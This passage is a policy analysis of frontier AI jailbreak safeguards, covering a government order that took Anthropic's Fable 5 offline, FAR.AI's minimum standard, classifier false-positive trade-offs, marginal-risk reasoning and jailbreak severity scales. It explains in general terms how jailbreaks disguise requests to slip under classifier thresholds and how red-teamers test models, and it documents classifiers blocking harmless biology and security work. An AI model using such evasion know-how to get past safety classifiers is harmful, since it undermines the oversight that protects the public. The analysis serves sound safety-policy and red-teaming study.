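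Many developers can block more jailbreaks than they do, even if nobody can block every one, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this. It lists common types of jailbreak and requires that no known or easily found example can reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues consider it complex to define how much security is enough, but much more straightforward to define a minimum. At a minimum, a developer should use the well-known defences that others in the industry already use against easily obtained attacks.

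The recommended defences include separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that follow a model's reasoning or internal activity. These defences are all publicly documented, and more than one frontier developer already runs some like them in its products.

In July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attack combinations, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against many. These results are strong evidence that better safeguards are feasible, so the developers of the weaker models cannot easily argue that nobody could have done better. They might still argue that they lacked the money or time, since FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

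Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The company could apparently close a gap in one domain while leaving similar gaps open in others, which suggests that a developer's priorities matter too.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes security as "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is fair for the attacks that FAR.AI tested, which all belong to known types with existing defences. It would be wrong if applied to every jailbreak, since the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only from failure to meet the standard, which means that attackers can exploit weaknesses that better engineering would have prevented.

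A standard based on current practice also cannot require safeguards that no developer has built. If a new model can do far more damage than its predecessors, every company's safeguards may meet the standard and still be too weak. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks, defences and models change. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge how much stronger safeguards should become as models grow more capable, and makes seven recommendations on this and related problems.

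The minimum standard would probably have helped Anthropic in June, because Amazon's technique was narrow and FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks. But it would not have addressed the officials' objection that a model with Mythos's abilities needed more protection than other models. Even if Anthropic had met the industry's best practice, it could have fallen short of what the officials considered safe.

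### Withholding the model or checking who uses it

A developer can always prevent the public from jailbreaking a model by not releasing it. Officials seem to have intended this. Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him on a call that the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Zvi.

No developer can meet a ban on jailbreaks while offering a capable model to the general public, but a developer could comply by releasing nothing. Anthropic in effect concedes this when it warns that such a standard would halt new releases. Whether releasing nothing would be reasonable depends on how much harm it would prevent and what the public would lose.

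Withdrawal can be temporary. FAR.AI mentions a leading developer that recently delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Anthropic could likewise have paused Fable 5 for a short time. Zvi thinks there was no real jailbreak of the model, but that Anthropic should still have taken it down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards. He means this as advice about dealing with the White House, not as a judgement that the model was dangerous.

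Limiting a model to verified users is less drastic, and it directly addresses the problem of finding and fixing flaws. A developer that knows a request comes from the team maintaining a piece of software doesn't have to guess the purpose from the text. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 this way, and OpenAI trains separate models for security work. OpenAI reports that one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. Defenders sometimes need this ability to prove that a flaw is serious, but a developer has good reason not to offer it to everyone.

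A company can vet a hundred organisations individually, but not hundreds of millions of users. Vetting can also fail, as officials feared it had with the South Korean telecommunications firm. And many people who repair software are volunteers or work for small firms, and may never get onto a list of trusted partners. If only verified users could ask a model to fix insecure code, these people would lose help with one of the most common programming tasks.

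Anthropic can show that perfect safeguards were out of reach without showing that it had to release Fable 5 to the public. An official could accept all of the company's technical claims and still conclude that a model with Mythos's abilities should stay with vetted partners until its safeguards improve. The official would have to judge that the existing safeguards leave too much risk, which does not follow from their being imperfect.

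Anthropic forecasts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the decision to release a model has to take that into account. Watching for misuse and repairing the safeguard quickly may be enough if most of the damage is limited or reversible. These measures are much less reassuring if one jailbreak could give someone a workable design for a biological weapon, because no later update can take the design back. In that case, the developer's inability to prevent the jailbreak is a reason to withhold the dangerous ability, regardless of who has to prove that the risk is acceptable.

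## What stricter safeguards cost and who pays

Making a safeguard stricter usually causes smaller losses than withholding a model, but someone still bears them. Many of these losses are easy to overlook because they consist of harmless requests that get a worse answer or none at all. When a developer complains that a requirement is too expensive, it may mean the effect on those requests, its own lost sales, or both.

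### Moving a classifier's boundary

A safety classifier in effect scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful requests that look fairly innocent, but it also blocks more innocent requests that look slightly suspicious.

Take a hypothetical service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and compare two settings of its classifier:

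| Setting | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Catches 99.9% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 0.1 | about 500,000 |

Each day, the stricter setting blocks about 400,000 more harmless requests to stop 0.9 more harmful ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate blocks many of them. Even at the looser setting, only about one blocked request in 1,000 is harmful.

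The stricter setting may still be a good choice. If each false positive costs the user ten cents' worth of time or quality, the extra false positives cost users $40,000 a day. The stricter setting is then worth it if the average missed request does more than about $44,000 of damage. A request that helps with petty fraud does far less damage than that. A request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100,000, well above the threshold. The stricter setting also lowers the chance that someone making 100 independent attempts gets through at least once, from 63% to about 10%.

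The ten-cent figure is also a guess, and the true amount depends on what happens after the block. Switching to a slightly weaker model may barely affect the user, while a refusal that stops a long automated job may waste hours of work.

### The safety margin

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a boundary of 0.5 separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as any. A request to build a chain of software exploits scores 0.9. If a jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by 0.5, it scores 0.4 and gets through. Moving the boundary to 0.2 creates a safety margin between 0.2 and 0.5. The classifier would then block the disguised request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores within the margin.

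Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5 so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, though it knew the false positives would frustrate users. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, a burden that users don't see. The wide margin partly compensated for the lack of a more accurate classifier, which Anthropic had not yet built. A strict safeguard can therefore be much more burdensome at launch than a few months later, so an estimate from launch week is a poor guide to the burden of a permanent requirement.

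Anthropic later published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, in four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. The classifiers should block these as well, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
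- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but says it still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, should go through, though the safety margin catches some of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that the second category is part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic intends the classifier to block this work even when an authorised penetration tester is doing it, so its count of false positives can leave those blocks out, although the tester still loses the help. An assessment of a safeguard's drawbacks should therefore include the harmless work it prevents, whether or not the developer meant to prevent it.

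### What users met at launch

In its launch post, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. Harmful requests are probably rare, so the false-positive rate may be close to that limit.

An average block rate of 5% could mean that every user is blocked in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty is blocked in every session. The evidence suggests something closer to the second. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test of the early safeguards, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked 43, including 11 of 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It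 blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

These rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. School biology appeared to set off the classifier more often than virology, but that difference is based on four questions. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, and a biology teacher would have found the model close to useless.

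Blocks also disrupt work more in some products than in others. The anonymous test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each block produced an error instead of an answer from a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that a flagged request through the API was also refused outright unless the customer had switched on fallback to a weaker model. It reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

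Security defenders had an experience similar to the biologists'. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself lists incident response as benign, so these were false positives even by its narrower definition.

Users can work around a block they know about. Anthropic at first gave users no sign that its safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models was active, but made it visible after complaints. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. The burden a hidden safeguard puts on users is particularly hard to justify, because the people affected can't report it.

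The classifier that Anthropic added in June to end the government's ban made things worse for programmers by flagging more harmless requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Without that number, we can't judge whether the classifier was worth adding.

Later versions recovered some of the loss. Logan Kelly of the software company Waxell quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" with Fable 5.1 in September, which Kelly compares with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because an intervention can be justified, but if nearly all blocked requests are harmless, both will fall by about the same percentage. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose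 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the current model still sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models.

### The biology safeguards

Biology is the clearest case of a developer accepting false positives to release a model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

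Most users benefited from this trade. A programmer, for example, got the model weeks earlier and lost nothing. Biologists may have lost a good deal. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, sped up parts of the company's own experts' drug design work about tenfold and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. These are the company's figures for its own product, and blocked biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so their loss was smaller than the tenfold figure suggests. Patients who might eventually benefit from faster research also lose something, though nobody can say how much.

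The August revision, on which Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It offers professionals in these fields separate programmes with identity checks and looser safeguards.

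An 85% drop doesn't by itself show that the classifier improved. In the hypothetical service, moving from the stricter setting to the looser one cuts false positives by 80% with the same classifier, but lets through ten times as many harmful requests. Anthropic credits a more precise classifier, but it also says that the boundary moved to allow more requests, and it didn't publish miss rates from before and after the change. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

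If most of the improvement came from better technology, both sides in a dispute over safeguards can cite the episode. A regulator can say that the early burden of a strict rule was temporary, since the developer found a less burdensome way to comply within two months. A developer can say that the first version of the rule blocked much harmless work for little extra safety.

### Monitoring and computing

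Computing is probably a small part of the cost. But the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newer classifier design comes from a research system, and may not match what Fable 5's classifiers cost to run.

Anthropic's rule of keeping prompts and answers for 30 days was more contentious. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but the rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft removed the model from its internal Copilot tool within about a day of launch because the rule conflicted with its own standard, but kept selling the model to customers.

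Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to enterprises that had found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Under the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while automated systems check them for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic doesn't charge for this but that customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Until the scheme is available to them, eligible customers can use the models with no retention. Anthropic presumably can't review several weeks of those customers' traffic in the meantime, so the public may bear some extra risk to protect business customers'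 privacy.

### What eighteen days offline cost

The shutdown was the largest cost Anthropic complained of in June, but the company's accounts show little sign of it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million for April to June, the quarter that contained almost the whole shutdown. That was Anthropic's first operating profit, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In the next quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed from 144% to 47% and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

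The shutdown is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, probably because the loss was small. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day that quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Suppose the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, and that customers moved half of this spending to Anthropic's other models. The loss would be about $115 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue. Both shares are invented, but the loss would have to be much larger to stand out. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so for much of the shutdown they lost access to a model they weren't paying extra for.

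Some customers seem to have received refunds. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering them, but the deadline in the headline came from users, not from Anthropic's published policy.

The June restrictions created longer-term uncertainty for Anthropic. In the prospectus for its public share sale, the company listed them among the government actions that could hurt its business and warned of "significant reputational harm" if something similar happened again, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate the effect at the time in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It kept its forecast of revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion a year, because most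 of Anthropic's products ran on models that the order didn't cover, but lowered the chance of a share sale by that month from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's median date, so the shutdown probably caused no serious delay.

The harm to defenders is harder to estimate. InfoQ reports that the Project Glasswing partners who use Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. At that rate, two weeks without the tool would delay the discovery of about 5,000 serious flaws, and attackers might find some of them first.

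That is probably too high. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order did not affect its other models, and the launch post had described Mythos 5 as comparable to or somewhat stronger than the earlier Mythos Preview in most cases. Partners who could return to the Preview would have lost little. Defenders outside the programme had only Fable 5, which already sent much of their security work to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 stayed online. They did lose Fable 5's help with writing and repairing ordinary code, which Moussouris considers the most valuable defensive use.

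The open letter from security experts has a related weakness. Ortutay reports that many of its signatories regularly used other models for security audits. If those models were nearly as good as Mythos, as the letter suggested, the order prevented little harm but also took little away from defenders.

### Private losses and public losses

If the shutdown had cost Anthropic $1 billion, that alone would not show that the government had asked too much. Some of the money would have gone to competitors, and the customers who switched to them would still have got their work done. A company that sells a dangerous product will also always lose money when someone makes it stop, whether or not stopping is right.

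Lost use is a better argument against stricter safeguards. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. If a safeguard prevents work like that, society loses the benefit. The argument is stronger for defensive work, because repairing a flaw in open-source software protects everyone who runs it, including people who have never paid Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue and profit don't measure that benefit.

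A company can lose at most what it owns, so if misuse of its AI causes more damage than it and its insurers can cover, victims or taxpayers pay the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the damage.

The hypothetical classifier shows how this can distort a careful company's decision. Suppose each false positive costs the user eight cents and the developer two cents in lost business. A missed harmful request does $100,000 of damage on average, and the developer bears 5% of it through lawsuits and lost customers. In total, the stricter setting costs $40,000 a day and prevents $90,000 of damage, so it is worth having. The developer, however, pays $8,000 and saves only $4,500. A developer that looked only at its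 own accounts would choose the looser setting and could truthfully call the stricter one unprofitable.

Anthropic did not fit this simple model in June, since Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic may have been protecting its reputation, trying to satisfy officials, or acting on its stated concern about catastrophic misuse. But the incentive remains, and it is likely to be stronger for a company with less of a safety reputation to lose.

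Officials have a distorted view too, because people will blame them if an attack follows a release they allowed, but hardly anyone will blame them for blocking 400,000 harmless requests a day. So an official may well choose a stricter setting than the public interest justifies, and a developer a looser one. Neither side's claims about what is reasonable are very reliable without the figures for misses and false positives.

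### When a strict standard would halt releases

Anthropic's most serious claim about costs was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new deployments across the industry. The claim depends on several conditions, but if it is true, the issue is larger than one firm's profits. It becomes a question of economic feasibility in safety law, which is whether an industry can meet a requirement and still operate.

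Officials would have to treat any jailbreak as grounds for recall, even one that reaches only the safety margin, and apply that rule to every frontier developer. Someone would also have to find such a jailbreak in every new model soon after release, which is very plausible for narrow jailbreaks, given the record.

The claim also requires repairs to be slow compared with discoveries. Fable 5 was online for about three days before the order and offline for about eighteen. A model that repeated this cycle would be available 14% of the time, and no business could rely on it. If a new jailbreak were discovered after every 30 days online and each repair took two days, the model would be available 94% of the time. Customers would complain, but companies would keep releasing models. The claim therefore depends heavily on how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak and how quickly an official can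 approve the fix, which makes the government responsible for part of the delay.

Finally, the claim that the rule would "essentially halt" releases assumes that developers would have no other acceptable way to release a model. The earlier return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations suggests that restricted releases could continue even under a very strict rule for public ones. A developer might also satisfy the rule by blocking whole subjects, as Anthropic nearly did with biology. "Essentially halt" is therefore too strong if restricted releases count. The claim that the rule would halt general releases of models as capable as Fable 5 is much easier to defend.

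Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. OpenAI released Astra in September, and Anthropic has released two further versions of Fable. These releases don't show whether Anthropic's warning was right, because no company has had to operate under the standard it warned about. Officials had let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic openly expected more jailbreaks.

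## Comparing a model with what is already available

A safeguard that blocks many harmless requests is hard to justify if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026. According to Axios' Anthropic source, once Amodei and other Anthropic officials knew the order was coming, they told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could do the same with other models. The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline, which is usually what other available tools already allow.

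### How the marginal-risk argument works

Suppose 100 criminals a year would ask a model to find simple flaws in other people's software. If no other tool could do this, blocking the requests would stop all 100. If 95 of them would switch to another model that works equally well, blocking would stop only five. The marginal risk is the harm from those five, although the model would have helped all 100. The block still affects every harmless user who asks for the same thing.

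The argument holds only if the other model is about as good, as cheap and as easy to reach, and an attacker who uses it is about as likely to get caught. Sometimes the other model is safer for the attacker, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no log for a developer to review. Blocking requests to a monitored model may therefore push some attackers to models that developers can't monitor.

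Developers were using this reasoning well before June. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the safety frameworks of the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says these frameworks are most useful for risks that the model increases, rather than those where it is just a similarly effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. Under Amazon's framework at that time, the test was whether a model gave a material "uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. By that measure, what Amazon's own researchers got out of Fable 5 a year later may have been unimportant.

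Anthropic also applies the idea to Fable 5's safety classifiers. It wants to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. What Fable 5 is allowed to do therefore depends partly on Anthropic's competitors, because as their models become able to find more flaws, Anthropic has less reason to block Fable 5 from finding them.

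### Anthropic's tests on other models

On 30 June, Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce Fable 5's one exploit demonstration, including those three and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

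If Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from 2025, could write the demonstration, doing so did not take exceptional ability. Anthropic does not say whether the smaller models also found all the flaws. It had already said on 12 June, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This matters because a substitute is harder for an attacker to use if it has to be jailbroken too.

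An outsider can only partly check these results. Anthropic's post names the models, and most are easy to get, but it doesn't include the code, the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. A model "can" find a flaw whether it succeeds once in 20 tries or every time. The difference may hardly matter for a single flaw, since 20 tries take little compute, but it would matter a lot to someone searching thousands of programs.

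An independent team could use Moussouris's description of Amazon's method to build a similar test from open-source code with known flaws and some newly planted ones. The planted flaws would be more informative, because a model may have read about the public ones in training. Amazon and the government have reviewed the original evidence, so they could repeat the comparison exactly. CAISI reportedly praised the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, but that praise doesn't address whether other models could do the same work.

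Anthropic's results are good evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained added little risk. Fortune similarly concluded from Moussouris's account that the jailbreak had not unlocked Mythos's most potent abilities. Zvi's proposed experiment would test whether the same request adds more risk with harder flaws.

The comparison also depends on who is making it. Five of the eight named models are Anthropic's own, so the company could restrict them. The US government could also restrict OpenAI's two, but not Kimi K2.7. Moonshot released earlier K2 models for anyone to download, and if it did the same with K2.7, nobody can withdraw it. For an official who could restrict every American model, the case for leaving Fable 5 alone therefore depends much more on what Kimi can do than on how many models Anthropic lists.

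### When everyone can point to someone else

Suppose two companies each offer a model that would help the same 100 criminals, and any criminal whom one model refuses will use the other. Each company can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, because blocking the requests on that model alone would prevent nothing. But if both companies blocked the requests, they would stop all 100 criminals.

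Some frameworks had this problem in their wording. Stelling and colleagues quote a threshold from Meta that applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" an attack. If two companies have equally capable models on the market, neither model uniquely enables the attack, so the threshold applies to neither. A regulator with authority over both companies shouldn't accept this reasoning from either, because its decision covers both models.

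Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and a rule allows any release that raises the current chance by up to 10%. After 25 releases that each raise it by the full 10%, the chance has grown by a factor of almost 11 (1.1^25), to about 1 in 920, although every release followed the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The Forum contrasts marginal comparison with a fixed historical standard, such as one set in 2023 and never adjusted. If that standard limited risk to twice its original level, the eighth release would break it.

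The most careless company could also end up setting everyone's standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. According to the Forum, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

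Under these conditions, OpenAI couldn't relax its safeguards because of a rumour about a competitor, or use a weak model's lax safeguards to justify relaxing those on a much stronger one. But suppose experts need 100 hours to break OpenAI's safeguards and one hour to break the competitor's. OpenAI could weaken its own until they took two hours to break and still be more protective. It would have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully risen, which is easier when the competitor's model has already raised it. A second careful company could then use the same reasoning to relax its own safeguards.

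In their December 2025 critique, Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest, and standards could weaken collectively. They quote Anthropic's policy of the time, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Anthropic had promised to stay more conservative than that competitor and to press the US government for regulation. Stelling and colleagues also marked Google down for a new provision that let it justify releases on the grounds that they increased risk only slightly relative to competitors.

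Comparing models on separate tasks can miss what a stronger model does by combining them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a weaker model succeeds at each 60% of the time while a stronger one succeeds 95% of the time. The weaker model can do any single step too, but it completes all five in only about 8% of attempts (0.6^5), compared with about 77% (0.95^5) for the stronger one. An attacker who notices each failure and retries can close some of this gap, but retrying takes time and skill, and a failed step in a real network may alert the defenders.

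### What the objections leave standing

The five-step example is an objection to testing single steps instead of whole attacks. If testers compare whole attacks, they will see the difference between the models, and a marginal comparison would then count against the stronger one. This should be the normal test for a frontier model, since the newest models tend to differ most from older ones on long tasks.

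The other objections are harder to answer, but a fixed baseline has problems too. The Forum argues that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if others don't. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals can buy a ready-made hacking tool today that didn't exist in 2023, refusing to explain how it works protects hardly anyone, even if the 2023 standard requires refusal.

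A marginal comparison is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because it directs effort to fixes that would change what attackers can do. A fixed ceiling is better for deciding how much risk the public should face from all models together. Under its earlier policy, as the Forum describes it, Anthropic combined the two approaches to some extent. It compared the risk a model posed before adding safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require.

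A regulator can also use the comparison to justify stricter requirements for the model with the weakest safeguards. The full title of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". If criminals blocked by Fable 5 move to Grok 4.5, tightening Fable 5's safeguards does little, while tightening Grok's may do a lot. This holds only for abilities that Grok has. If only Fable 5 can do something, criminals have no other model to move to, so Fable 5's own safeguards matter.

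Under a comparison rule used in European railways, a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. French engineers call the rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and the European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to set an acceptable risk. Because the comparison is of overall safety, designers can accept slightly more of one kind of accident, such as injuries at the doors, if they make up for it elsewhere. Each system has to be at least as safe as the last, so overall risk cannot rise from one to the next.

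The rule works partly because the existing railway is a good baseline. It has years of accident records, and the public has in practice accepted its risk. A competitor's chatbot with poor safeguards has neither advantage. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model adds to those already in use.

Fable 5's closest equivalent to the old train is probably Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model with its own safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded about 11 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, so Fable 5 easily passes on the frequency of failures. But GAMAB concerns total harm, so Fable 5 would be the more dangerous model if each successful attack on it did more than 11 times as much damage as one on Opus 4.8. The officials who called Mythos's abilities exceptional were in effect claiming that this ratio of damage per success was large, but nobody has published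 an estimate of it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, centred on marginal risk. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

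An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners, public hacking software and comparable public models. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If only some of the output works and it takes an expert to tell which, the score falls.
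- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill at prompting AI models, since capability gain already covers skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

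If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower.

It must be possible to raise a score because adding up the axes can hide a serious danger. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease and 0 for the rest, while another scores 2 for discoverability and 1 on each of the other axes. Both total 5, but the first gives one research team expert-level help with something severe, while the second gives many people a little help with minor things. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, the lack of a quick fix, and a jailbreak that could become much worse when combined with another known one.

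### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs relied on to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log one specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, capability gain would have been high because the attacker would have had no other way to learn of the flaw. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have added nothing for breadth. An assessor could still have raised the final level, since Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software as one example of a reason to do so.

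Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. The model has behaved the same way as before, but the baseline has changed because the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This is clearly right as a measure of what the answer is worth to an attacker, but less convincing as a measure of the technique. A prompt that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might get it to find an unknown flaw tomorrow. Responsible testers have good reason to use old or planted flaws, as Amazon's researchers did, because nobody gets hurt if the results leak. Their findings are likely to score low on this scale. Amazon's would presumably be CJS-0, judging by Anthropic's own test results.

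The draft says that a jailbreak would be worrying if it let Fable 5 reliably find types of flaws that no other model can. Someone has to try a technique on such flaws to learn whether it does this, so a fair procedure would require that test before anyone scores capability gain as zero. The draft also doesn't make clear whether an assessor may raise a level after a zero has stopped the scoring. A final version should probably allow it.

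A moving baseline can also lower a jailbreak's rating while the danger to the public rises. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 is CJS-3 in June, and in September a rival releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. Capability gain falls to zero, so the unrepaired jailbreak drops to CJS-0. Anthropic could reasonably stop treating the repair as urgent. A government would have to treat the rival's release as the emergency, but a scale for grading jailbreaks does not rate the danger from such a release.

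### The scales from CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS published Hayum's proposal, which also has four axes, four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria. The universality axis is close to Anthropic's breadth. The unlocks axis measures how dangerous the content is, from harmless or already available material to severe harms that were "otherwise out of reach", so it includes a marginal comparison. The diffusion axis measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

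The remaining axis, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent. Its scale would reflect some of that difference under breadth or capability gain, but readers couldn't see it from the final score.

CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes and no rule that a zero on one axis ends the assessment. This makes its scale less predictable, but it also makes it harder for an assessor to stop early because of one favourable judgement. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Government testers would then run the kind of comparison that Anthropic ran itself in June.

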